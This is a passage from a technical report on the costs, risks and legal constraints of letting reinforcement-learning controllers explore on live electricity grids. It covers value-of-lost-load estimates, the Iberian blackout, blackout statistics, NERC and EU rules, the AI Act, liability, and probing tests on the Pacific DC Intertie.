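Some warning signs do not meet the scale's criteria. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a web page that reproduces part of the panel's report, states that the oscillations before the Iberian blackout met none of them. During the incident, voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds. If the generators had stayed connected, operators could have had a very close call that day without an official investigation.

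Incident records are biased in two directions. They leave out untested actions that did no harm, which makes such actions look more dangerous than they are. They also leave out actions that removed a grid's N-1 security for an hour without anyone noticing, which hides how often operators have been lucky.

Better records would reduce both biases. Power Magazine reports that the Iberian panel recommended that operators check every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation, not only those that precede a blackout. To estimate the risk of exploration, an operator would also have to record each switching action, whether a calculation preceded it, and whether the grid was still N-1 secure afterwards.

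Without such a count, an operator cannot tell whether the risk from an exploring controller would be acceptable. A controller that acts every five minutes and chooses at random 1% of the time (ε = 0.01) takes about 1,050 random actions a year. It would cause a major outage about every nine and a half years if one random action in 10,000 caused one, or about every 950 years if one in a million did.

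## Cost estimates: what an exploratory action puts at stake

An operator can calculate how often random actions would have to black out part of a grid for exploration to cost more than it saves, although nobody knows how often they actually would. The calculation requires a price for the electricity that customers would go without, the size of a large outage, and an estimate of what a better controller would save.

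### The value of lost load

Analysts usually price an outage using the value of lost load, an estimate of the harm to customers per megawatt-hour of electricity not supplied. Most official studies base it on surveys in which researchers describe an outage, such as an hour without power on a winter evening, and ask people how much they would pay to avoid it or how much compensation they would accept. London Economics' *The Value of Lost Load (VoLL) for Electricity in Great Britain* mainly used a choice experiment, in which people choose between options and researchers infer the value of an outage from their choices.

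Researchers can also estimate production losses by dividing a country's economic output by the electricity it uses. This is quick and cheap, but it misses harms such as spoiled food and lost data. A third method uses observed choices, such as how much companies already spend on backup generators.

A newer survey for Great Britain, NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, estimated the value of lost load at £23,271 per megawatt-hour. The earlier London Economics figure is £23,575 in 2025 prices. The value per megawatt-hour has hardly changed because people now want less compensation for a short outage but also use less electricity.

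NERA warns that outage costs per megawatt-hour can mislead. Suppose a household wants £12 for losing an hour of power in winter and £10 in summer, and would have used 0.6 kilowatt-hours in the winter hour and 0.4 in the summer one. The winter outage does more harm, but its cost per megawatt-hour is lower, at £20,000 compared with £25,000. NERA found this pattern in its own results.

Official values differ widely across the European Union. Reichl, Rusch and colleagues (2024) compared them in *Implementation of the EU methodology for electricity adequacy metrics*, a study for ACER, the agency that coordinates national energy regulators. The highest and lowest were €62,000 per megawatt-hour apart. Adjusting for inflation, price levels and how much output each country produces per unit of electricity reduced the gap to €35,000. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in how countries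 did their studies. Surveys of how much compensation people would accept give systematically higher values than surveys of how much they would pay. No member state had fully followed the common EU method.

Values based on short outages may also be too low for long ones. *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025), from the British distribution company Electricity North West, starts with the value of lost load and adds household costs that arise only in long outages.

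### Estimates for the Iberian blackout

Three published estimates of what the April 2025 blackout cost Spain differ by a factor of at least four:

| Who made the estimate | Cost to Spain |
|---|---|
| CEOE, the main business lobby | €1,600 million |
| Spanish government | up to €800 million |
| CaixaBank Research | less than €400 million |

CEOE published its figure the day after the blackout, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. It noted that some industrial ovens had been damaged and that oil refineries might need a week or more to resume full operation. According to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025), the economy minister called the government's figure a preliminary upper limit and attributed about half of it to lower consumer spending.

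CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used the bank's records of card payments and cash withdrawals. Household spending fell by 34% on the day of the blackout, but people made up more than half of that drop over the next two days, leaving a net loss of 15% of a normal Monday's spending. The researchers assumed that investment, exports and public spending did not change, so their estimate leaves out the industrial losses that CEOE described.

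The value of lost load gives a much higher figure. If Spain lost 25,000 megawatts of demand for an average of eight hours, 200,000 megawatt-hours went unsupplied. At NERA's value and an assumed exchange rate of €1.15 to the pound, each megawatt-hour is worth about €27,000, so the blackout would have cost €5.4 billion. This figure is higher partly because people would pay to avoid inconvenience and worry, which economic output does not measure. A British average also may not suit a long outage in Spain.

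### An expected-cost example

The expected yearly cost of exploration is

N × p × E × V

where N is the number of random actions a year, p the chance that one of them causes a large outage, E the electricity not supplied in that outage, and V the value of lost load. The example uses these figures:

- **Random actions (N):** 1,051 a year, assuming ε = 0.01.
- **Outage size (E):** an assumed 10,000 megawatt-hours, such as 5,000 megawatts for two hours. The alternative is an outage of 200,000 megawatt-hours, the size assumed above for Spain.
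- **Value of lost load (V):** €27,000 per megawatt-hour, NERA's British figure at the assumed exchange rate.
- **Yearly saving:** €106 million, an assumed 5% of the German congestion costs that a better controller could affect.

The German costs come from *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026), a summary by the country's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Congestion management, which includes redispatch, cost a provisional €3,071 million in 2025. Of this, €952 million went mainly on keeping reserve power stations available and did not depend on how much operators used them. A better controller would not reduce that part, at least at first, but it might reduce the remaining €2,119 million.

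| Assumed chance of an outage per random action | Expected yearly cost, 10,000 MWh outage | Expected yearly cost, 200,000 MWh outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | €284 million | €5,675 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | €28 million | €568 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | €2.8 million | €57 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | €0.3 million | €5.7 million |

Exploration costs more than it saves if more than about one random action in 2,700 causes the smaller outage, or if more than about one in 54,000 causes the larger one.

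The value of lost load matters less than the chance of an outage, which is far more uncertain. Values of €8,000 and €70,000, which are as far apart as the extremes in the EU, put the threshold for the smaller outage at about 1 in 800 and 1 in 7,000.

The comparison understates the risk of exploration and overstates its benefit. It counts only outages from deliberately random actions, although an untrained controller's preferred actions are also guesses. It also attributes the whole saving to live learning, when a controller trained in a simulator might achieve most of it. If live learning added only one of the five percentage points, the threshold for the smaller outage would be about 1 in 13,400.

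However, the benefit of exploration can continue after the exploration ends. If the operator let the controller explore for a year and then used the improved policy for ten years, the threshold would be about 1 in 270 for the smaller outage and 1 in 5,400 for the larger.

### What a year without an outage would show

If an operator runs a trial of n independent random actions and counts no outages, the true chance of an outage per action could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A year of 1,051 actions without an outage would therefore rule out only chances above 1 in 350. At 1 in 350, the controller would cause three outages a year on average, at a cost of €810 million even if all of them were of the smaller size.

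To show that the chance of an outage was below 1 in 2,700 per random action, the operator would need about 8,000 such actions without an outage, which would take more than seven years. Showing that the chance of the larger outage was below 1 in 54,000 would take about 153 years.

### The heavy tail of blackout sizes

The calculation so far assumes that the size of the outage is known, but blackouts have no typical size. Researchers often describe the largest ones with a power law:

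P(size > x) = (x / x₀)^−α

Here x₀ is the size above which the law applies, and the exponent α determines how quickly blackouts become rarer as their size increases. A blackout of more than 10,000 megawatts is a tenth as likely as one of more than 1,000 if α is 1, and a hundredth as likely if α is 2. A distribution in which very large events remain this common has a "heavy tail".

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) fits this law to 22 years of blackout records, separately for the western and eastern North American grids. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) uses records from the same period but adjusts them for demand growth. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) studies costs to customers at five US distribution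 companies.

| Data | Measure | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Western grid, Carreras and colleagues | Demand disconnected | 0.98 ± 0.10 |
| Eastern grid, Carreras and colleagues | Demand disconnected | 0.82 ± 0.06 (poor fit) |
| North America, Hines and colleagues | Demand disconnected | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Five distribution companies, Ahmad and Dobson | Cost to customers | 0.73 to 1.47 |

The exponent matters because the mean of a power law is αx₀/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. With Hines and colleagues' estimate of 1.2, the mean is six times x₀. Across their margin of error, from 1.1 to 1.3, it falls from eleven times x₀ to about four. No blackout can be larger than the grid, so the true mean is finite, but it depends heavily on the few largest events.

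Estimates from other places also vary. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists earlier results for New Zealand, Sweden, Norway and China equivalent to α between 0.6 and 0.8. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues that such low values come from fitting all the data, and that methods that focus on the largest blackouts clearly indicate a finite mean. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that when European events were measured by energy not supplied, the power law described only about 15% of them. The tail is heavy in all these data, but its exact shape is uncertain.

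### Why small outages say little about the mean

Carreras and colleagues tested how accurately a short record can be used to estimate mean blackout size. The western grid had about five blackouts a year of more than 100 megawatts. They generated 200,000 simulated blackouts from the historical distribution, with a mean of about 1,500 megawatts and a standard deviation of about 4,500, and calculated the average for each simulated year. The average was below 1,000 megawatts in 66% of years and within 500 megawatts of the true mean in only 15%. Even a ten-year average came that close only slightly more than half the time.

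An operator that watched an exploring controller for a year would therefore probably underestimate the damage per outage, even if the controller caused five outages that year. If it caused one every few years, the operator would have almost no data for an estimate.

The rare large blackouts also account for most of the expected cost. Carreras and colleagues compared blackouts of 100 to 1,000 megawatts with larger ones. If cost rises in proportion to the demand disconnected, the larger ones contribute two to three times as much expected cost. If they also last longer, as the researchers thought likely, they contribute about twelve times as much. Hines and colleagues found no significant link between size and duration, which favours the lower estimate, although they considered the duration records poor.

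Ahmad and Dobson propose averaging the logarithm of the cost, which a company can estimate reliably from 6 to 17 years of records. For four of their five companies, estimating the ordinary mean as reliably would take at least a hundred times as many events. The logarithmic average is useful for tracking whether large outages are becoming worse, but it cannot replace E × V in the example because an operator comparing costs with savings needs the ordinary mean.

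These statistics may not apply to exploration, because the historical records include storms and hurricanes, and outages that begin with a switching action may have a different range of sizes. An operator can cap the loss by choosing where the controller acts. If the controller can at worst disconnect one 5-megawatt feeder for an hour, each failure costs about €135,000. Even if one random action in 100 did this, the expected cost would be €1.4 million a year. The operator would see about ten failures in the first year, enough for a rough estimate of the risk.

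### Who gains and who pays

In Germany, customers pay for congestion management through their network charges. Bundesnetzagentur's *Secure system operation* (2025) states that operators recover the cost of reserve power stations in this way. Savings on such costs would therefore mostly lower customers' charges, and the operator would keep little unless the regulator allowed it a share.

Customers also bear most of the harm from an outage, since the value of lost load measures their losses. The operator still faces investigations, possible penalties and damage to its reputation, so it has good reason to refuse exploration even when customers as a whole would benefit.

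Customers would also share the gains and losses unequally. €106 million a year is about €1.30 for each of Germany's roughly 83 million inhabitants. At the US average of 300 customers per megawatt that Hines and colleagues use, the 5,000-megawatt outage would cut off 1.5 million customers, who would lose about €180 each. They might reasonably object that they had never agreed to the experiment.

A blackout can also make electricity more expensive afterwards. In *After the Blackout*, Barrutiabengoa, Cubero and colleagues (2025) found that adjustment services, which keep the Spanish grid secure and balanced, made up as much as 60% of the wholesale price in May 2025. They attribute this to the operator's precautions, which in effect added a "risk premium". The value of lost load does not include such costs.

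### The cost of not learning

Refusing to explore also costs money if the controller would otherwise have improved. At the assumed saving of €106 million a year, a ten-year delay would cost Germany about €1.06 billion, the same as four of the smaller outages in the example.

Germany also loses renewable electricity to congestion. In 2025 operators curtailed 9,379 gigawatt-hours, or 3.5% of the country's renewable generation. The compensation they paid fell by 22%, mainly because higher market prices reduced the subsidy part of the payment, while the amount curtailed barely changed. Compensation is therefore a poor measure of how much renewable electricity goes unused.

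These losses are the strongest reason to look for a safe way to learn, but only part of them counts in favour of live exploration, because operators can also reduce congestion by building lines and train controllers in simulators. Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that costs in that quarter were about €784 million, 11% lower than a year earlier, partly because of grid expansion.

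The savings from better control are also uncertain. RAND, an American research institute, modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings reduced average electricity costs by about 10%. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. In separate simulations, the whole grid began to perform worse once enough of its operators used AI, because the others struggled to respond to unexpected decisions. RAND recommends that regulators set up test environments where companies can try AI before using it on the grid.

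Some live learning is easier to justify on distribution grids, where an operator can limit each failure to a small area. Congestion on these grids also caused about 34% of Germany's renewable curtailment in the first quarter of 2026, up from 21% a year earlier.

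## Reliability standards, grid codes and liability

An operator that decided live exploration was worth the risk would still have to comply with reliability standards, grid codes and liability law. The main rules that bind North American and European operators do not mention exploration. They set limits that the grid must stay within, and some require an assessment or approval before an operator acts or installs something new. Most of the legal obstacles to exploration are therefore inferred from general duties, and some of these inferences are much stronger than others.

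### Operating limits in North America

NERC's standards become binding in the United States when FERC approves them. They cover the bulk electric system, roughly the equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, so they don't apply to most distribution feeders.

The main standard for day-to-day operation is NERC's TOP-001-6, *Transmission Operations*, which uses two kinds of limit. A system operating limit can simply be a line's rating. An interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL) is one whose violation could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or a cascade. Operators may exceed each IROL only for a set time, called Tv, which can be at most 30 minutes.

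| Requirement | Duty of the transmission operator | Likely effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|
| R8 | Tell the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider area, and the neighbours it knows to be affected about operations that could result in an emergency | The operator would have to give warning of trials it knew to be this risky |
| R12 | Never exceed an IROL continuously for longer than its Tv | The controller could not leave the grid in such a state to collect data |
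| R13 | Ensure a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes | A controller could take about six five-minute actions between assessments |
| R14 | Start a plan to end any violation of an operating limit that monitoring or an assessment reveals | Staff would have to respond even if the controller was still learning from the violation |
| R18 | Use the strictest value where operating limits differ | The controller could not rely on the higher of two limits for the same line |

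These duties concern how long a violation lasts and how the operator responds, but they do not forbid every action that might cause one. If a controller pushed the grid over an IROL with a Tv of 30 minutes and reversed its action after ten minutes, the operator would not have broken R12, although it would have had to start its plan for ending the violation during those ten minutes.

A real-time assessment has to cover the effects of possible failures as well as present conditions. In the earlier example of three parallel lines, it would show that the grid could not survive a second outage. But a controller that opened its line for only five minutes could remove and restore the margin between two assessments. This is less likely in the many control rooms that run the calculation every few minutes.

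R1 is broader and requires each transmission operator to act to maintain the reliability of its area. A regulator could reasonably argue that a random, unchecked action undermines that reliability. But R1 does not define which actions count as maintaining reliability, so an operator that had checked its controller's options beforehand would have a good answer.

Small violations could also create a lot of work. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-001-6* (2021) records a complaint about an earlier version of R14, which treated all violations alike regardless of duration or risk. Members of the drafting team and observers worried that control room staff would have to log a response to every brief, low-risk violation. The current version keeps the wording of R14, but R25 requires operators to use the reliability coordinator's method for deciding what counts as a violation.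 A controller that often pushed lines slightly over their ratings would therefore create more work for staff in some areas than in others.

### The retired rule on unknown states

An older standard, TOP-004-2, came closer to a ban on exploration. Its requirement R4 obliged operators to treat an "unknown operating state", meaning one for which nobody had determined valid operating limits, as an emergency and return to proven limits within 30 minutes. A controller that tried a substation arrangement nobody had studied could have put the grid in such a state. FERC's case against Florida's reliability coordinator after the 2008 blackout included a similar allegation.

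NERC has since retired TOP-004-2, and no requirement in TOP-001-6 mentions an unknown operating state. NERC's *Mapping Document Project 2014-03* (2014), a draft that matches old rules with proposed replacements, lists R12 and R14 of the new standard as replacing the general duty to operate within limits. The nearest equivalent for unknown states appears to be the half-hourly assessment in R13, because an operator that assesses its grid this often should not go long without knowing its limits.

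Under the old rule, the lack of limits was itself an emergency, whereas an operator now has to act when it finds a violation. This matters for exploration because, if a controller tried a new arrangement and the next assessment found no present or potential violation, the operator could leave the arrangement in place.

The rules on switching that affects neighbours also became less specific. Transmission operators formerly had to notify the other affected operators and coordinate with them before taking equipment out of service if this would burden a neighbouring grid. If time was too short, they had to give notice as soon as possible. The draft replaced this mainly with R8, which requires notice of operations that could result in an emergency. A topology action that loads a neighbour's line more heavily without creating an emergency therefore complies more easily with the current text.

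An operator can assess an unfamiliar arrangement only if its grid model is good. The same NERC draft referred to another standard, MOD-033, which requires planners to compare their models' steady power flows and response to a disturbance with the behaviour of the real grid at least once every 24 months. These checks make the model more trustworthy in conditions that have occurred, but they provide little evidence of its accuracy for arrangements the operator has never used.

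### Prior approval of automatic schemes

The strictest obstacle in North America may be PRC-012-2, the standard for remedial action schemes. NERC defines these as schemes that detect predetermined conditions and automatically take corrective action, such as changing generation, disconnecting customers or reconfiguring the network. A typical scheme disconnects a power station when a particular line fails. According to NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the standard is meant to prevent such schemes from introducing unintentional or unacceptable risks. FERC approved it in September 2017 (*Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard*, 2017).

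The procedure works as follows:

1. Before putting a new scheme into service, its owner sends a description to the reliability coordinator.
2. The coordinator has four months to review it, unless the two agree on another schedule.
3. The owner resolves every problem the coordinator identifies and obtains its approval. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* gives poor coordination with other equipment as an example of such a problem.
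4. At least every five years, the planning coordinator checks that the scheme still does its job and, as FERC summarises the requirement, avoids adverse interactions with other schemes and with protection systems.

The owner has to repeat the first three steps whenever it changes how the scheme functions, including any change to the scheme's logic that does more than correct errors.

A learning controller that rearranges substations when a line reaches 95% of its limit could well count as a remedial action scheme. If so, most updates to its policy would be changes to the scheme's logic, which need approval. A controller that updated its policy every day would need 365 approvals a year, but four-month reviews allow only three rounds. The owner must also analyse each operation of the scheme within 120 days. If the controller acted on all 1,051 yearly chances counted earlier, that could mean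 almost three analyses a day.

Some learning controllers would fall outside these rules. NERC's definition excludes automatic generation control, voltage devices that respond only to measurements at their own substation, and automatic sequences that start only when a human operator triggers them. A controller that adjusts one transformer's taps could therefore learn without this approval, as could one that only recommends actions to staff.

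It is less clear whether a topology controller responds to "predetermined" conditions, since its designers do not list when it will choose each action. An owner could seek approval for the whole learning procedure, with a fixed list of permitted actions, instead of for each update. PRC-012-2 does not explicitly provide for this, and the coordinator would have to decide whether every policy the controller might learn was acceptable.

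### Whether new network weights count as a change

A neural network learns by changing its weights, the numbers that determine which action it chooses, while the program that runs it stays the same. CIP-010, NERC's standard on changes to the computer systems that operators use to run the grid, does not mention weights.

*CIP-010-4 R1* (Ferris, 2025), a September 2025 presentation from the regional enforcement body Texas RE, was still based on the fourth version of the standard. This version requires operators to keep a baseline for each system, listing its operating system, installed software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. Operators must authorise any change that departs from the baseline and, for the most important control-room systems, test it before putting it into use.

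An auditor could treat the weights as part of the custom software, because they determine what the controller does. The operator could reply that weights are data, like a demand forecast, and that the installed program has not changed. The wording supports either reading. If weights count as software, the operator would have to authorise and test each update, so it would probably collect data for a week or a month and update the controller in batches. The controller could still explore between updates, because it can choose actions at random even with fixed weights.

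The successor text, NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (CIP-010-5), makes the operator's position easier. It drops the baseline and covers changes that alter how cyber security controls behave. New weights would not normally affect passwords, network access or protection against malicious code, so they would probably fall outside the rule, though they might fall within it if a supplier delivered them as part of a software update. It also allows records that authorise a system to make changes automatically.

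Even where CIP-010 applies, the tests it requires check whether cyber security controls still work after a change, not whether the controller makes good switching decisions. A new set of weights could pass these tests and still cause the controller to open the wrong line. CIP-010 therefore does little to prevent exploration or to protect the grid from its effects.

### Penalties and guidance on human control

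The maximum penalty for breaking a NERC standard is $1 million per violation per day, adjusted for inflation. FERC's January 2025 adjustment raised it to $1,584,648. A 30-day violation could cost up to $47.5 million, although actual penalties depend on how serious the violation was and what the operator did about it. An operator can face a penalty even if nobody lost power. NERC gives R12, R13 and R14 of TOP-001-6 its highest risk rating, which tends to raise the penalty.

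In a 2024 white paper on artificial intelligence in real-time operations, NERC also advised that human operators should have the final say over what such systems recommend. An exploring controller that carries out its own actions would not follow this advice. But the white paper is guidance, so a grid operator can be penalised for departing from it only if doing so also breaks a binding standard.

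The industry mostly describes the technology in similar terms. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as decision support that gives staff information and recommendations. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on the subject in 2022. It warns that reducing human oversight can leave people understanding less about how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

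Exploration might still be possible with a human in the loop. A controller could propose an unfamiliar action, and staff could approve it after a calculation. The controller would learn more slowly, because staff would reject some proposals and it would learn nothing about those actions. But this arrangement would fit most of the rules above.

### European operating rules

In the European Union, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* directly binds transmission operators. Each operator must try to keep its grid in the normal state, rather than the alert or emergency state, and is responsible for dealing with violations of its security limits.

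A controller that removes the grid's N-1 security can put the grid in the alert state. ENTSO-E's *Draft Network Code*, a forerunner of the current rules, stated explicitly that all customers still have power in this state. The operator must then prepare and activate remedies to restore N-1 security.

Three provisions affect exploration most directly:

- **Article 21** lists what operators must consider when they choose a remedial action. They have to weigh its effectiveness and cost, and the risk that it will fail or cause a fault.
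- **Article 23** requires an operator to assess the impact of a remedial action that affects other operators, and to do so in coordination with them.
- **Article 35** requires operators to simulate each failure on their list and assess whether the grid would remain within its limits.

Together, these rules come closer than TOP-001-6 to requiring operators to predict an action's effects before taking it. The conflict with exploration is clearest for a topology action that could overload a line in another country. When an action affects only the operator's own grid, Articles 21 and 35 still require some assessment, but they do not specify how precise it must be. An operator could argue that it is enough to calculate that all twenty actions on a list are secure, even if nobody knows which of them works best.

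The rules on remedial actions also assume that an operator acts to keep the grid secure or make it secure again. Opening a line purely to learn what happens is hard to describe as a remedy. The exemption from the N-1 criterion during switching also fits poorly, because it covers the change from one arrangement to another, not the time the grid spends in the new one.

National rules may be stricter. SONI, which operates the transmission grid in Northern Ireland, describes N-1 security as the key standard it must meet "at all times" under its licence. It allows exceptions for emergencies and for periods when parts of the grid are unavailable. Experiments fit neither exception, so SONI could hardly justify an exploratory action that left its grid without N-1 security on a normal day.

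Under the EU's 2019 Electricity Directive, national regulators must be able to impose penalties of up to 10% of a transmission operator's annual turnover for breaches of these operating rules, or ask a court to do so, but EU law does not set a single fine.

### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply, on both transmission and distribution grids. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

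A controller that prevents overloads would probably qualify as a safety component under the Act. One that only reduces redispatch costs is less certain to qualify because its purpose is economic, but if it can open lines, a malfunction could endanger people who depend on electricity. The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading, since it describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function.

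High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. Operators originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including electricity supply, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The date for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, is now 2 August 2028.

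The Act does not prohibit learning after installation. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This could easily happen on a grid. A controller that wrongly learns that opening a line is dangerous will stop opening that line and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. More exploration would help with this problem.

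Article 43 requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system complies, after a substantial modification. Changes caused by continued learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could probably use this exception for a controller that learns to choose among twenty tested actions. It would be much harder to use for a controller that might learn any policy, because the provider could not describe the result beforehand.

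Under the Act, the provider of a grid system carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A transmission operator that develops a controller for its own use counts as the provider. The Act is therefore more permissive on this point than PRC-012-2, which requires another organisation to approve each functional change.

### Testing under real-world conditions

Article 60 of the AI Act allows providers to test a high-risk controller on a live grid before it has passed its conformity assessment, under a plan that the responsible authority has approved. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the provider remains liable for any damage it causes.

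A test can last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six. Over a full year, a controller that acted only when lines were heavily loaded would get about 1,051 chances to act, as assumed earlier. A test could therefore produce useful data for adjusting an existing policy, but hardly enough to train one from scratch.

The Act describes these tests as a way to gather data and verify that a system meets the legal requirements. Training an inexperienced controller on a live grid fits that description only loosely, although the description does not rule out improving a system during a test.

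Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Most topology actions meet this condition if "decision" means only the switching command, but an action that might start a cascade fails it if the word also covers the consequences. The word "effectively" supports the stricter interpretation, because a right to reverse a decision is of little use if relays split the grid before anyone can exercise it.

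The provider generally needs informed consent from the people who take part in a test. The residents of a 50-household street could give it, and anyone who refused could stay on a feeder without the controller. A transmission operator could not ask millions of customers for consent, so a requirement that covered every connected customer would rule out tests on transmission grids. The operator might argue that people who only use electricity are not participants, and the definition in the Act leaves room for that argument.

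Providers that break their main duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### Voltage limits on distribution grids

Distribution companies have more freedom because many of their rules concern the quality of supply over time. The European voltage standard, EN 50160, averages voltage over ten-minute intervals. In low-voltage networks, 95% of a week's averages must be within 10% of the nominal value, and all must be between 85% and 110% of it. National law or the supply contract determines whether these limits are binding, and some countries have stricter ones.

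A week has 1,008 ten-minute intervals, so up to 50 of them, or a little over eight hours, can have an average between 85% and 90% of nominal. A controller that acts every five minutes with ε = 0.01 takes about 20 random actions a week. Even if each one pushed a different interval below 90%, the feeder would still comply, as long as no average fell below 85% and low averages from other causes did not exceed the rest of the allowance.

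There is no such allowance for high voltage, so every average must stay at or below 110%. This is a drawback for operators who want to use learning controllers on feeders with many solar panels, where high voltage is often the main problem.

Averaging also allows brief periods of high voltage. If the voltage is 1.14 times nominal for five minutes and 1.04 times nominal for the next five, the ten-minute average is about 1.09. The feeder passes this part of the standard, although the higher voltage may have damaged customers' equipment or disconnected their solar inverters. A company that lets a controller explore should therefore set limits on the actual voltage and not rely on the average.

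American utilities commonly follow the ANSI C84.1 standard, which sets a normal range of 5% either side of nominal and a somewhat wider range for occasional use. In the earlier feeder example, the controller raised the voltage at the far end to 1.056 times nominal, which is above the normal range but just below the wider range's upper limit of about 1.058. The same voltage is well within the limits of EN 50160. How far a controller can legally explore therefore depends on the country, even where the feeders are alike.

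EN 50160 classifies an interruption as long if it lasts more than three minutes, and many European regulators base their reliability statistics on long interruptions. A controller that disconnected a feeder and reconnected it within three minutes might not affect the company's figures, though customers would still notice. If the controller made decisions only every five minutes and waited for the next one to reconnect the feeder, the interruption would count as long.

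### Who pays for an outage

The rules above apply to the operator whether a person or a program sends the switching command. A supplier may have to reimburse the operator under their contract, but the operator remains responsible to the regulator for what the controller does.

Operators' liability to their customers is often limited. American utilities supply electricity under filed terms called tariffs, which commonly exclude compensation for outages unless the utility was grossly negligent or caused the harm deliberately. In 1981, New York's highest court upheld a finding that Consolidated Edison was grossly negligent in the 1977 New York blackout, in a suit brought by a grocery company. The court defined gross negligence as a failure to exercise even slight care.

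Texas gives its grid operator even more protection. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which generally prevents people from suing it for damages.

Under German law, if a network operator was only ordinarily negligent, a low-voltage customer cannot recover purely financial losses and can recover at most €5,000 for damaged property. The operator's total liability for property damage from one event is also limited, unless it caused the damage intentionally. The limit is €40 million for an operator with more than a million customers.

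The 5,000-megawatt outage in the earlier example cost 1.5 million customers about €180 each, or €270 million in total. If one such company served them all, it would be liable for at most 15% of that amount in property damage. Much of the €270 million would be inconvenience and lost business, for which customers might receive nothing. These caps make exploration cheaper for the operator than for customers as a whole.

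However, German law weakens this protection for financial losses by presuming that the operator was at least grossly negligent unless it proves otherwise. An operator could prove this more easily if it had calculated the effect of each permitted action, kept the controller away from protection settings and limited the trial to a few feeders. If it had let an untrained controller switch transmission lines without checks, a claimant could point out that researchers had warned about this since at least 2003.

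A network operator can be liable for damage even if it was not negligent. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a network operator counted as the producer of the electricity it transformed to low voltage, and was therefore liable under product liability law when an overvoltage damaged a household's appliances. A controller that explored voltage settings could expose the network operator to many small claims of this kind.

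The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends these rules to software, including AI systems, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider its ability to continue learning. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Suppliers of learning controllers therefore have their own reason to restrict exploration. The directive protects individuals and excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a factory would have to claim for damaged equipment under other laws.

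### Proof after the Iberian blackout

Anyone claiming compensation usually has to show that a particular act or omission caused the loss, which can be very hard after a large blackout. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout found no single sufficient cause. The Spanish government's report, in June 2025, criticised both Red Eléctrica's planning of voltage control and how some power stations responded. Red Eléctrica and the power companies each disputed their share of the blame.

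The day after the blackout, a judge at Spain's National Court opened a criminal inquiry into possible computer sabotage, not the operators' decisions. The Spanish authorities can impose fines of up to €60 million for very serious breaches of electricity law, but they would first have to establish which company breached which duty.

A learning controller would make it easier to prove whether its actions contributed to an outage. It could record every measurement it received, the action it chose and whether the choice was random. If a line tripped half an hour after an exploratory action, investigators could use these records to simulate the grid with and without that action. The results would help the operator's defence if the action had been harmless, but seriously damage it if the action had removed the grid's remaining safety margin.

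## Live trials: what has been tested on operating grids

System operators disturb working grids to learn how they respond, and some have done so for decades with customers connected. Some automatic controllers also adjust equipment on live grids from minute to minute, using measurements instead of a detailed model. A ban on all live experiments would therefore rule out things that operators already do safely. But people chose or limited these experiments beforehand, and trials of learned controllers on public grids are much rarer.

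### Probing signals on the Pacific DC Intertie

The power stations of western North America share one alternating-current grid that stretches from Canada to Mexico. Distant groups of generators can swing against one another through the long lines between them. Engineers measure how well the grid damps these swings by disturbing it slightly.

The tests use the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line between Oregon and Los Angeles that can carry more than 3,000 megawatts. Power electronics control its flow, so engineers can vary it in an exact pattern and look for that pattern in measurements hundreds of kilometres away. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that runs the northern end, scheduled four bursts at five-minute intervals in one part of its 2025 test plan, with one burst at each of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 hertz. In each burst, BPA varies the flow by 20 megawatts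 in either direction for four cycles. The slowest burst lasts 40 seconds and the fastest four seconds, which leaves more than four minutes to examine the response before the next one. A test director from the agency's operations staff schedules the tests through the dispatcher who handles outages.

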